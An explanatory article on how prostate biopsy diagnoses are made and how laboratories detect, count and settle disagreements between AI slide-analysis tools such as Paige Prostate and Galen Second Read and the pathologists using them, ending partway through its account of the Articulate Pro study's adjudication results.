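# How digital pathology handles disagreement between AI tools and pathologists

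## How a tissue diagnosis is made and why readers disagree

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue, traditionally on glass slides under a microscope. In digital pathology, a scanner turns each glass slide into a high-resolution picture, called a whole-slide image, which the pathologist reads on a screen. Some hospitals now also analyse these images with artificial intelligence (AI) tools that label slides as suspicious for cancer or suggest a grade. Sometimes the tool's output differs from the pathologist's judgement on the same slide or case. Researchers call this a disagreement, discordance or discrepancy, and someone has to settle it before treatment begins.

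Much of this work has focused on prostate biopsies. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), a study of one AI tool in three English hospitals, gives several reasons: prostate cancer diagnoses are rising, pathologists are in short supply, and different pathologists often grade the same tumour differently. Pathologists disagreed about grading long before the software existed, and most ways of handling that disagreement also predate it.

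### From needle to signed report

In a prostate biopsy, a clinician uses a needle to remove thin cylinders of tissue, called cores, from several sites in the gland. Some cores may come from spots that looked suspicious on an MRI scan. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes how one English hospital trust prepares the tissue. The laboratory sets the cores from each site in a block of paraffin wax and cuts three sections, called levels, from the block to lower the risk of missing a small tumour. Two levels go on one glass slide and the third on another. Staff stain the slides with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine dyes in pathology, and scan them. Other hospitals divide cores and levels among blocks and slides differently.

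One patient therefore yields many images. The 1,613 cases that Browning and colleagues included came to at least about 14,000 H&E slides, nearly nine per case. Pathologists usually decide whether each sampled site contains cancer, then combine the sites into one diagnosis for the case, rather than reporting on each image. At the trust that Jia and colleagues describe, the case diagnosis takes the highest Gleason score from any specimen. The international reporting guide from ICCR (2024) accepts reports by specimen, by case or both. The AI tool, by contrast, analyses one slide at a time. It can miss cancer on one slide without affecting the patient's diagnosis if another slide from the same man shows the tumour.

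When a gland looks neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant on H&E, the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry (IHC), which uses antibodies to mark particular proteins. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* that benign prostate glands have basal cells around their edge, and cancerous glands lose them. If antibodies against basal-cell proteins don't stain a rim around a suspicious gland, it is probably cancer. However, some benign conditions lack the rim in places, and a rare cancer keeps the staining. Each test also needs a fresh tissue section, reagents and extra time. Before they had the AI tool, pathologists at the three English hospitals ordered IHC in 26% to 40% of cases.

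The pathologist authorises the report at sign-out. A multidisciplinary team then discusses it and decides whether to offer the patient treatment or active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and postpone or avoid surgery and radiotherapy.

That decision leans heavily on the Gleason score, which describes how far the tumour has lost the normal architecture of glands. In pattern 3, as *4D pathology* (2024) sets out, the cancer still forms separate, well-shaped tubes. Pattern 4 covers poorly formed, fused or sieve-like glands, and in pattern 5 the cells lie in cords, in solid fields or singly. On a biopsy the pathologist adds the most common pattern to the highest remaining one. Patterns 1 and 2 have all but dropped out of use, so scores run from 6 to 10. Since 2014 the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) has sorted them into five Grade Groups:

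| Grade Group | Gleason score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 or 10 |

Grade Groups 2 and 3 both contain patterns 3 and 4 and differ only in which one predominates. If one pathologist estimates that pattern 4 makes up 45% of the tumour and another estimates 55%, they assign different grades even though they saw nearly the same thing. Men in Grade Group 1 are candidates for surveillance, while guidelines have favoured treatment for higher groups. Browning and colleagues note, however, that recent changes have made the border between Groups 1 and 2 less decisive.

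When a biopsy contains a few worrying glands that fall short of a cancer diagnosis, pathologists may report atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP). Anbarasan, Raslan and colleagues (2024), in *Prostate cancer detection after atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP)*, found the diagnosis in 4.7% of prostate samplings at one centre over about ten years. Of the 237 men who had another biopsy, 32.5% had Grade Group 1 cancer and 24.1% had Grade Group 2 or higher. Only half of the men with ASAP had a repeat biopsy, and those who did tended to have higher levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate disease, so these figures may well exaggerate the risk for the whole group. Pathologists lack clear criteria for ASAP. Its share of cases in the English study ranged from 2.9% to 9.2%, depending on the hospital and the phase of the study, and ISUP discourages the term.

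### What an AI tool returns

Paige Prostate Suite, the product used in the English hospitals, labels each H&E slide as either suspicious for cancer or not. According to Jia and colleagues, it also marks the spot most likely to contain cancer on a suspicious slide and offers a tissue map that obscures all unsuspicious areas. Another module suggests the two Gleason patterns and estimates the length and percentage of tumour. The tool has no separate slide label for ASAP.

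Tools of this sort typically compute a number and derive the label from it. The research model that Blilie and colleagues tested produces a probability of cancer for each slide, and a threshold turns that probability into a yes or no. At a threshold of 0.50, a slide counts as positive if the probability is at least 50%. At 0.01, a probability just above 1% is enough. The model also produces a heatmap of the regions that most influenced its output, which can conflict with the label. On slides where the model missed cancer at the 0.50 threshold, the heatmaps still highlighted suspicious areas.

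### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Blilie and colleagues chose hard slides, for which the original pathologist had needed IHC. The slides came from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway. According to the reference standard, the diagnosis a study treats as correct, 105 had cancer and 129 were benign.

| Stavanger slides | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, positive label | 96 | 105 |
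| Cancer, negative label | 9 | 0 |
| Benign, positive label | 9 | 25 |
| Benign, negative label | 120 | 104 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancer slides that the model labels positive. At the higher threshold, it was 96 out of 105, or 91.4%. Specificity is the share of benign slides that the model labels negative, which was 120 out of 129, or 93.0%, at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised sensitivity to 100% and cut specificity to 80.6%. Changing the threshold therefore creates or removes disagreements with the pathologist, even though the model and the tissue stay the same.

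A pathologist looking at a positive label needs the positive predictive value, the share of positive labels that are correct. At the 0.01 threshold, it was 105 out of 130, or 81%. The negative predictive value, the share of negative labels that are correct, was 104 out of 104. Both values depend on how common cancer is. If the model kept its sensitivity and specificity at the 0.50 threshold on 1,000 slides, only 100 of which contained cancer, it would flag about 91 cancer slides and 63 benign ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 59%. When most slides are benign, a pathologist who rejects a flag will therefore often be right.

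Agreement between two readers needs its own measure, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides by the most that the readers could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two pathologists each call 80 of 100 biopsies cancer and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, well below the raw agreement of 0.90. On the customary scale, which *Grade Group accuracy is improved by extensive prostate biopsy sampling* (2023) takes from Landis and Koch, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is near-perfect. Variants of kappa handle more than two readers or give partial credit for near misses, so values from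 different papers are only roughly comparable.

### How far pathologists disagreed before AI

In *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*, Hietikko, Mirtti and colleagues (2024) had six specialists independently read 85 prostate biopsies. Agreement on whether a biopsy contained cancer had a kappa of 0.90. Kappa fell to 0.65 when the readers had to choose between benign and the five Grade Groups. All six gave the same answer in 18 cases, of which 13 were benign and five were cancers. The readers could not consult colleagues, as they would have at work, so agreement is probably somewhat higher in routine practice.

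General pathologists also agree more often on whether cancer is present than on its grade. In *Multinational, Multicenter Evaluation of Prostate Cancer Tissue in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2024), pairs of readers agreed on whether cancer was present in 94% to 98% of cases, but African general pathologists matched an American specialist's Grade Group about 46% of the time in the first round and 56% in the second. Browning and colleagues put the usual kappa for Gleason grading at 0.4 to 0.5 among general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 among specialists.

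Pathologists' grades also vary in routine practice, outside reading exercises. Flach, Willemse and colleagues (2021), in *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer*, examined the reports of 35,258 Dutch patients from 40 laboratories. The share of cancers in Grade Group 1 ranged from 19.7% at one laboratory to 44.3% at another. Laboratories see different patients, but adjusting for age, PSA level and the number of cores did not reduce the variation. Pathologists within the same laboratory also differed significantly in 15 of the 21 laboratories where they could be compared. In the laboratory with the widest range, pathologists put between 21.6% and 67.5% of their cancers in Grade Group 1. Each pathologist graded different biopsies, so the data cannot show who was right. But a man's chance of being a candidate for surveillance probably depended partly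 on where his biopsy was sent.

Most of the difficulty is in telling Gleason pattern 3 from pattern 4. Hietikko and colleagues explain that a well-formed gland cut at an angle can look poorly formed, and the pathologist has to judge which it is.

Other pathologists can usually check for a missed cancer by looking at the spot again, cutting deeper into the block or ordering IHC. *Diagnostic significance of reassessment of prostate biopsy specimens by experienced urological pathologists* (2022) reports that specialists at a referral centre reread 1,325 biopsy cases from outside hospitals and found an overlooked cancer lesion in 79 (6%). The lesions averaged 0.71 mm in length, and only one changed the patient's highest Grade Group. These checks can still fail to settle whether cancer is present. Blilie and colleagues had two pathologists re-examine six low-grade Stavanger slides that the model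 had called benign and the original report had called cancer. With the IHC available, the pathologists would have diagnosed one as benign and three as only suspicious.

There is no equivalent of the basal-cell stain for a disputed grade. Jia and colleagues therefore call an AI grade that differs from the pathologist's "discrepant" rather than "wrong", since more than one score may be reasonable in a borderline case and the tool learned from human opinion. Researchers often use a panel of experts as the reference standard. The evidence review *Low-risk prostate lesions* (2023) reports that 85 pathologists and trainees graded 7.0% of cases too high and 22.5% too low compared with one such panel. This imbalance suggests a shared tendency to undergrade relative to the panel, not only random variation.

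When a man has his prostate removed, pathologists can grade the whole gland and compare that grade with the biopsy grade. In 210 patients at the referral centre, the outside hospitals' biopsy grade matched the surgical grade in 34.8% of cases and the specialists' regrading matched it in 50%, which suggests that expertise helps. But a needle samples only part of the gland, so a biopsy grade can fairly describe the cores and still differ from the grade of the whole tumour.

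### How laboratories settled disagreements between people

Pathologists who are unsure of a diagnosis usually ask a colleague. At one of the English hospitals, they sought at least one further opinion in 8.3% of cases before AI was introduced. At another, a second pathologist routinely reports on every case. Browning and colleagues observe that a request for an opinion usually includes a specific question, such as whether a borderline tumour is 3 + 4 or 4 + 3. This saves time, but the second pathologist starts from the first one's framing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who read the case separately.

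The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) strongly recommends that laboratories have procedures for reviewing cases to detect disagreements and possible errors, and that they carry out these reviews in good time, meaning before treatment starts and preferably before sign-out. A correction issued later may never reach a doctor who has since taken over the patient's care, and the patient may already have read the original report. Ideally the reviewer is independent and at least as expert as the original pathologist.

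Laboratories can review a random sample of cases or target the risky ones, such as diagnoses they rarely see. The error rate they find depends greatly on which cases they review. The College gives rates from 0.1% to 10%, and the older figures in *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies* (2008) show a similar spread. A department that double-read its general workload blind found major discrepancies in 0.29% of cases, while hospitals that reviewed the diagnoses of patients referred to them found discrepancies with consequences for treatment in 5.5%.

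Some errors are found only after sign-out, and the laboratory then issues an amended report. The College advises laboratories to track these reports to find patterns of error. Departments may also hold discrepancy meetings. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies* (2025) audited two English departments, in Wigan and Salford. It used the minutes of their discrepancy meetings to count confirmed discrepancies by subspecialty and to examine how the meetings had shaped the departments' written procedures.

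If reviews show that colleagues keep disagreeing about the same thing, the College recommends consensus conferences, agreed criteria and sets of calibration slides that everyone reads. For grading, it also suggests using established scales, often with fewer tiers, that focus on the borders between grades that matter for treatment. This suggestion was not among the five recommendations in the guideline's first edition, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2016). The Finnish readers agreed more when they had fewer categories, with a kappa of 0.65 for six, 0.70 for three and 0.90 for two. Some of that gain comes from having fewer borders to disagree about, and the report becomes less detailed.

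The evidence for all this is decent but not strong. Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026), who wrote the new edition, base the first recommendation on 52 studies, 40 of them retrospective and observational, and rate its certainty as moderate. They also list drawbacks: more work, slower reports and possible tension between colleagues.

One member of their panel, Liron Pantanowitz, had already seen an AI tool and pathologists disagree in a test of prostate software at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. He told CAP Today that they differed on 30 slides, which the team took to colleagues and outside experts for a consensus review. He expected disagreements in clinical practice to be handled the same way: "You can ask for help from your partners, and you can run other stains."

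## Where the AI enters the reading and what counts as a disagreement

The Pittsburgh team could list 30 disputed slides because it had answers from both the software and the pathologists. Hospitals do not always have both. A pathologist who settles on a diagnosis before looking at the AI's output can compare the two. If the output is on the screen from the start, the pathologist may never form a separate opinion, which can prevent a disagreement from arising.

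A pathologist can use the AI after making a first diagnosis (a second read) or while making it (a concurrent read). A laboratory can also run the software separately from the reading, for instance to sort the queue of cases. The most detailed public procedures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes summaries of the intended use of devices it allows onto the market. Hospitals may work differently in practice.

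### Second read

In September 2021 the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, an early relative of the suite later used in the English hospitals. The FDA described it as the first AI software designed to pick out the area of a prostate biopsy image most likely to contain cancer. It gave no help with grading or measuring a tumour. The agency's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes in readable form as Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, sets out this sequence:

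1. The laboratory scans the slide, and the software analyses the image in the background.
2. The pathologist examines the whole slide and decides on "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which means that more information is needed.
3. Only then does the pathologist activate Paige Prostate and see its output.
4. If the slide's label is suspicious, a single mark appears at the most suspicious spot. If not, the viewer displays a message that there is no area of interest.
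5. A pathologist who has already found cancer need do nothing more. One who chose "no cancer" or "defer" re-examines a suspicious slide, starting at the mark, and can switch the mark off to see the tissue clearly.
6. The pathologist keeps the diagnosis or changes it, after ordering stains or asking colleagues if necessary.

The written procedure includes only changes of diagnosis towards cancer, from "no cancer" to "defer" or "cancer", or from "defer" to "cancer". A pathologist who has diagnosed cancer and then sees a "not suspicious" message also disagrees with the tool, but the procedure does not require a second look. This makes sense for a tool meant to catch overlooked tumours. However, pathologists in the manufacturer's study sometimes changed a diagnosis in the other direction. After seeing the tool's output, each changed on average about 9 of 356 benign slides from "defer" to "no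 cancer".

In this sequence, the pathologist must make a decision before the AI is activated but doesn't have to save it. A laboratory that keeps only the final report will therefore have no record of any disagreement that ended with the pathologist changing the diagnosis.

Galen Second Read, designed by the Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics, is a narrower second read. The FDA (2025) cleared it in January 2025 for prostate biopsy cases that a pathologist has first called benign. Ibex has since renamed it Ibex Prostate Detect (Clarke, 2025, *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI-powered prostate cancer diagnostic*).

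With Galen, the pathologist diagnoses the case first. If the diagnosis is benign, the software then analyses all the slides in the case. It measures how much tissue each image contains and how much of it is blurred. If both measures are acceptable, it calculates a score for the likelihood of cancer. A score above a preset threshold triggers an alert, and the pathologist can open the slide with its score and a heatmap of the suspicious region. Slides below the threshold produce no further output.

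The reviewing pathologist then has three options:

- **Confirm** the alert, changing the diagnosis from benign to malignant.
- **Reject** it, after which "no additional action is required".
- **Seek more information** by the laboratory's usual means, such as IHC.

A pathologist can reject an alert without giving a written reason or getting a colleague's agreement. The FDA refers in some places to further review by "a pathologist" and in others to "a second pathologist review", so it is unclear whether the pathologist who missed the cancer may also dismiss the alert. ASAP does not clearly fit any of the options, because confirming an alert means changing the diagnosis to malignant.

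The two products expose different disagreements:

| First diagnosis | AI result | Paige Prostate (2021) | Galen Second Read (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Suspicious | Prompt to re-examine the slide | Alert, with three options |
| Benign | Not suspicious | Message, no further step | No alert |
| Cancer | Suspicious | No further step | No analysis |
| Cancer | Not suspicious | Message, no further step | No analysis |

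Paige Prostate analyses each slide separately, whereas Galen runs only when the pathologist has diagnosed the whole case as benign. If a pathologist finds cancer on one slide but overlooks a second tumour on another, Paige Prostate could draw attention to the second slide. Galen would not analyse it, because the case has already been diagnosed as cancer. The patient would still have a cancer diagnosis, but the report could understate the extent or grade of the disease.

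Both procedures also leave shared mistakes hidden. If the pathologist and the software both miss a cancer, they agree, so nobody has a reason to look again. The absence of a Galen alert is even weaker evidence against cancer if the image was too blurred to score, because the software never assessed it for cancer.

### Concurrent read

In a concurrent read, the software finishes its analysis before the pathologist begins, and the pathologist can consult the output at any point. The same product can support either arrangement. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, a briefing from NICE, which advises the English health service on new technology, describes pathologists viewing the tissue and the AI results at the same time. The FDA's sequence for Paige Prostate relied on the pathologist waiting to activate the software.

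One FDA-authorised tool is used in cervical screening, where laboratory staff look for abnormal cells in a sample spread on a slide. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes Hologic's system, which scans the slide, which may hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and selects the ones that look most relevant. The reader sees a gallery of five rows of six images next to a picture of the whole sample, and can request six more images for each row. The software fills the first four rows with abnormal cells where it can, then with the cells needed to judge whether the sample is adequate. The last row shows any infectious organisms.

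The reader must go through the entire gallery before reaching a diagnosis, and can also move around the full image. If doubt remains, the reader examines the glass slide under a microscope. A pathologist reviews abnormal cases.

Genius arranges cells in rows by diagnostic category but gives no overall diagnosis. A reader may think that a particular cell is in the wrong row, but that is a smaller dispute than whether the patient has a disease. Leaving the only abnormal cells out of the gallery is a more serious error and easier to miss, because the reader will discover it only by finding those cells in the full image.

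When a tool does give a verdict, the laboratory can compare the AI's label with the final report, but it can't tell what the pathologist would have concluded alone. A pathologist who would have called a slide benign might notice the AI's mark and report cancer. The label and the report would then match, just as they would if the pathologist had found the tumour without help or had accepted a false alarm because of the mark. Only cases in which the pathologist overruled the software appear as disagreements, so a low disagreement rate in concurrent reading is weak evidence of how often the two would have differed independently.

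### Checks and triage outside the reading

Triage software analyses cases before a pathologist opens them. It might move suspicious cases to the top of the queue or send them to a specialist. The laboratory may show pathologists the software's label for each case, or only the order of work. If it shows only the order, a pathologist can diagnose a prioritised case as benign without realising that the software had labelled it suspicious. Someone has to compare the stored labels with the signed reports to find such disagreements.

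A laboratory can also run the software after the reading and have a coordinator return only the mismatches to pathologists. If the matching rule selects benign reports that the software labeled suspicious, cancers that the software called benign will not be returned. Galen also starts from a completed diagnosis, but it shows its alerts directly to the pathologist.

Some triage schemes could go further and let pathologists skip slides that the AI labels negative. No disagreement could arise on those slides, because no pathologist would have read them. The FDA does not allow this use of Galen. Under its clearance, the output must not be used to rule out cancer or replace the pathologist's assessment.

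Other software runs separately because it checks image quality. *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (Imaging Technology News, August 2026) reported clearances that included AI-assisted quality control. The FDA has a product class for non-diagnostic software that finds artefacts in slide images. Devices in this class can't disagree with a pathologist about cancer, but checking images could prevent some disagreements. In testing, Paige Prostate wrongly labelled 25 of 417 benign slides suspicious, and the FDA's summary attributed the errors to blur from uneven tissue thickness, pen marks and other artefacts.

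Some newer products also predict how a known cancer will behave, such as ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA cleared on 4 May 2026. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains that a pathologist must already have diagnosed breast cancer in the surgical specimen. Staff upload the slides that share the highest tumour grade and enter the patient's age, the tumour's size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. The software then classes the patient's risk of the cancer spreading to distant parts of the body as low or high. The pathologist confirms that the uploaded image contains cancer and approves the report before it goes to the treating doctor. A low-risk result for an aggressive-looking tumour may surprise that doctor, but it doesn't contradict the diagnosis. A sister product for prostate cancer led the FDA to create a separate device class for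 prognosis in 2025.

*FDA Product Code QPN* listed only two devices in its class as of May 2026, Paige Prostate and Galen, so both procedures the FDA has set out in that class for finding cancer in tissue are second reads. Tempus' *Navigating the new frontier* reports that Paige also has two tools with the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, one for breast cancer in lymph nodes and one for several types of cancer. That designation gives manufacturers closer contact with the agency during development, but not permission to sell.

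### Deciding what counts

Once both answers exist, the laboratory still needs a rule for comparing them. Each choice in that rule changes the number of disagreements.

Disagreements can be counted by slide or by case. If a man has two disputed slides but his other slides plainly show cancer, there are two disagreements by slide and possibly none by case. The Innolitics copy of the 2021 summary describes a reader study in which 16 pathologists looked at 527 slides, each from a different patient, first without the AI and then immediately with it. Sensitivity rose by 7.3 percentage points on average with the AI. The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower", partly because men usually have several biopsies and many have cancer in more than one. The pathologists also could not order the extra tests they would have used in practice.

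A disagreement can also concern the location of the cancer. In a separate test of the software alone, Paige Prostate failed on 17 of 311 cancer slides, giving a sensitivity of 94.5%. It labelled nine of the 17 benign, and it labelled the other eight correctly but put the mark somewhere other than the cancer. If the study had ignored location, sensitivity would have been 97.1% (302 of 311). The eight slides are awkward for a hospital to classify because the software's label matches the diagnosis of a pathologist who finds the tumour, but its mark is on the wrong tissue.

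The laboratory also has to decide how to treat an uncertain answer. The Paige Prostate reader study counted "defer" as positive, which is reasonable because a pathologist who defers will investigate further. On average, the pathologists called 18 of the 171 cancer slides "no cancer" before seeing the AI's output. After seeing it, they changed about 11 of those to "defer", which still left them needing further tests or another opinion, and about 3 to "cancer". If only a firm diagnosis of cancer had counted as positive, sensitivity would have risen from 75.6% to 80.2%, a gain of 4.6 points instead of 7.3.

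Laboratories need a different rule for grading than for detection. The 2021 version of Paige Prostate did not assign grades, so it could not produce a disagreement about one. Software that suggests Gleason patterns can produce many. If a laboratory counts any difference in Grade Group, a pathologist's 3 + 4 and the AI's 4 + 3 are a disagreement, however close their estimates of pattern 4. If it counts only differences of two or more groups, it ignores that pair, but it also ignores a difference between Groups 1 and 2, which may matter more to a man considering surveillance. A third rule would count any difference that could change treatment. This is closer to what patients care about, but the laboratory has to revise the rule whenever treatment guidelines change.

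Tumour length and percentage also need a tolerance, since two measurements will rarely match exactly. Where a laboratory grades a case by its highest-grade specimen, as the English trust does, a disagreement over a lower-grade specimen may not change the diagnosis. The laboratory could reasonably record that disagreement to monitor the software without delaying the report.

Even a precise rule for disagreement will count some differences that have little to do with judgement. Ibex scanned the same 38 benign slides three times with one scanner and one operator. Galen classified 33 correctly on the first run, 35 on the second and 33 on the third, so at least two slides changed label between runs. If a laboratory rescans a disputed slide, the disagreement may disappear, but that doesn't show who was right.

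### How slide alerts become case alerts

Ibex tested Galen without a pathologist's help on 347 cases from three sites, two of them in the United States. Pathologists had originally called every case benign, so each alert was a disagreement with the first diagnosis. Two experts independently reviewed each slide, and a third reviewed any slide on which they differed. The majority view became the reference standard. Slides showing cancer or ASAP counted as positive.

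| Galen alone | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Per slide | 81.0% | 91.6% |
| Per case | 80.8% | 46.9% |

The two specificities describe the same software at the same threshold, but one is measured per slide and the other per case. Slides counted as benign if the experts found them benign, and cases if all their slides were benign. A benign case counted as a false alarm if Galen flagged even one of its slides, so Galen raised false alarms on 8.4% of benign slides but 53.1% of benign cases.

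The gap comes from repeated chances to be wrong. Suppose that every benign slide has a 0.916 probability of escaping an alert, and that the result on one slide has no bearing on the others. The probability that a benign case with *n* slides escapes altogether is then 0.916 multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this equal to the observed figure for cases gives:

0.916ⁿ = 0.469

n = ln(0.469) / ln(0.916) ≈ 8.6

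If errors on different slides were independent, about 8.6 slides per case would account for the fall in Galen's specificity from 91.6% per slide to 46.9% per case. That is an ordinary number for a biopsy, and the English hospitals had nearly nine slides per case. In 100 benign cases of that size, Galen would wrongly flag about 72 of the 860 slides, spread over about 53 cases.

Which figure matters depends on how the laboratory handles alerts. A pathologist who reopens only the flagged slides re-examines 72 of 860, which may not take long. But if the laboratory holds each report until someone has dealt with its alerts, more than half the benign reports have to wait.

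The threshold controls this burden, and a small change in specificity per slide has a large effect per case. The table shows the share of benign cases with at least one false alarm, assuming independent slides:

| Slides in the case | 91.6% specificity per slide | 99.0% specificity per slide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% |
| 4 | 30% | 4% |
| 8 | 50% | 8% |
| 12 | 65% | 11% |

To limit false alarms to 10% of benign cases with 8.6 slides, the software would need a specificity of about 98.8% per slide. A manufacturer could reach that by raising the threshold, but the software would then miss more cancers. A hospital can't calculate how many more from the FDA's summary, which gives Galen's accuracy at only one preset threshold.

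Local conditions can have a similar effect even when the threshold stays the same. Paige Prostate's specificity was 96.7% on benign slides from the institution that supplied its training data and 91.9% on slides from outside. On the same assumption of independence, a benign case with nine slides would have a 26% chance of a false alarm at the first specificity and 53% at the second. A hospital whose staining or scanning differs from the developer's could face twice as many false alarms as it expected.

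The slides in a case are only approximately independent, however, because they share one man's tissue and often the same batch of stain and the same scanner. If inflamed glands cause a false alarm on one slide, they may well cause another on the next, particularly if both slides come from the same block. False alarms then cluster in fewer cases, so it takes more than 8.6 slides per case to produce the observed result. Variation in case size has the same effect, because small cases raise the share of cases with no false alarm by more than large ones lower it. The 8.6 is therefore best taken as an effective number of independent slides, and the true average was probably higher.

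The published margins of error suggest about 17 benign slides per case. The 95% confidence interval for specificity per slide runs from 90.9% to 92.3%, and an interval that narrow would ordinarily require around 6,000 benign slides. If false alarms occurred independently across 17 slides, 78% of benign cases would have had at least one, well above the 53% that Ibex observed. The estimate of 17 is rough at best, because other intervals in the summary don't fit such simple counts.

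Galen's sensitivity was almost the same per case as per slide, even though a tumour present on several slides offers several chances of an alert. This is probably because a cancer overlooked by the first pathologist is often small and confined to one slide, so the other slides add chances of a false alarm but no further chance of finding the tumour. The scoring rule was also strict, counting a case as a miss if Galen missed the cancer but flagged a benign slide from the same man. In practice, that alert might still lead a pathologist to look through the rest of the case.

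The share of alerts that are correct depends on how often the first diagnosis was wrong. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 cases called benign actually contain cancer or ASAP. At the accuracy Ibex measured, Galen would correctly alert the pathologist to about 24 of them and raise false alarms in about 515 of the other 970. Roughly one alerted case in 22 would justify changing the diagnosis. The FDA accepted this loss of specificity on the basis that laboratories could manage it with measures such as additional stains. Part of the work of finding the 24 cases therefore falls to the laboratory, which also has to resolve the 515 false alarms.

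## Settling disagreements before the report is issued

The FDA's procedure for Galen lets a pathologist reject an alert without a further check. Articulate Pro, the English study by Browning and colleagues, used a stricter rule during one phase. A pathologist whose diagnosis conflicted with Paige Prostate in specified ways had to obtain IHC or a further opinion before issuing the report.

The study began in June 2022 and ran for about two years. The three hospitals first recorded their normal practice without AI, then tried the tool in a small pilot, followed by a second-read phase and a concurrent-read phase. The second-read phase matters most here because it produced three answers for the same case: the pathologist's own, the AI's and the final report. The paper calls the hospitals sites A, B and C, in random order to keep them anonymous.

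Each case in this phase went through six steps:

1. The pathologist diagnoses the case without AI, including any IHC, deeper levels or further opinions it needs.
2. The pathologist enters the intended report in the study's database and locks it.
3. The pathologist opens the AI's output, including its suggested grade.
4. The pathologist compares the two answers for the whole case and records any discrepancy.
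5. If the discrepancy meets the protocol's definition, the pathologist adjudicates it by IHC or a further opinion, whichever seems more suitable.
6. The pathologist authorises the final report.

The lock keeps the pathologist's original answer on record, even if the pathologist changes it a minute later. The FDA's sequence for Paige Prostate does not ensure this.

### Which disagreements needed adjudication

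The protocol divided diagnoses into two groups. The first was benign and prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia (PIN), in which abnormal cells stay inside existing glands, and the second was ASAP and cancer. A suspicious flag required adjudication if it was "the only flag on a case" and would, if correct, move the case from the first group to the second. Read literally, that wording exempts a benign case with two flagged slides, which the hospitals very likely did not intend.

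The rule also required the pathologist to adjudicate when the AI flagged nothing but the pathologist had diagnosed ASAP or cancer. Neither of the FDA's second-read procedures has a step for that disagreement.

Pathologists who had already found definite cancer in one part of a case could disregard flags they disagreed with elsewhere. For the grade, they compared the AI's highest Grade Group with their own, ignoring any grade the AI gave to tissue they considered benign, PIN or ASAP. These exemptions save work, but together they can let an important disagreement go without adjudication. Suppose a pathologist finds Grade Group 1 cancer on the left of the prostate and considers the right side benign, while the AI flags the right side and grades it as pattern 4. The flag needs no adjudication because the man already has cancer, and neither does the grade, because the pathologist sees no cancer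 on the right. If the AI is correct, the report understates the grade, and nobody except the reporting pathologist has to consider the disagreement.

Browning and colleagues also exempted differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5, reasoning that the distinction seldom affects immediate treatment. It could matter for prognosis, but they would have needed five to ten years of follow-up to find out.

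Some grading differences come from convention rather than the tissue. An article in the bulletin of the Royal College of Pathologists (2021) attributes avoidable variation in prostate reports to pathologists' use of different reporting rules. The English hospitals gave their pathologists a common set of criteria, which should have removed some of this variation between pathologists, but not necessarily between pathologists and the software.

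A colleague who gave a further opinion could see both the original diagnosis and the AI's output. The hospitals chose this to stay close to how pathologists ordinarily consult each other. A pathologist who chose IHC could presumably read the stain without consulting anyone, so adjudication did not always involve a second person.

ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), the study's earlier entry in a public registry, calls for extra tests and review where pathologists "have changed their original diagnoses" because of the AI. Under that rule, a pathologist who dismissed the AI's output would have needed no one's agreement. In the published protocol, the disagreement itself triggers review, so the process can catch a wrong dismissal as well as a wrong change of mind. The registry entry also lists tumour length and the number of cancerous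 cores among the changes to be measured, but the published rules sent neither to adjudication.

### How many cases went through it

Sites A and B completed the phase with 386 cases.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 250 | 136 |
| Adjudication required by the protocol | 91 (36.4%) | 51 (37.5%) |
| Adjudication chosen by the pathologist | 14 (5.6%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Exempt differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5 | 9 (3.6%) | 9 (6.6%) |
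| Reports changed | 12 (4.8%) | 9 (6.6%) |
| Changes that might have affected management | 3 | 2 |

Pathologists therefore adjudicated 158 cases (41% of the total) and changed 21 reports (5.4% of all cases). Five of those changes (1.3% of all cases) might have affected the patient's management. That is one changed report for every seven or eight adjudications, and one possible effect on management for every 32. Before the AI was introduced, pathologists at site A sought a further opinion in 8.3% of cases. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 41%, since adjudication could also mean IHC, but the protocol plainly created a lot of extra work.

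Most of the adjudication concerned grading. The AI and the pathologist gave different Grade Groups in 66 of 183 cancers at site A and 48 of 98 at site B, 114 in total. Eighteen of these were exempt, and the hospitals failed to adjudicate another four for reasons that Browning and colleagues could not establish. That leaves about 92 grading disagreements, roughly two-thirds of the 142 adjudications that the protocol required.

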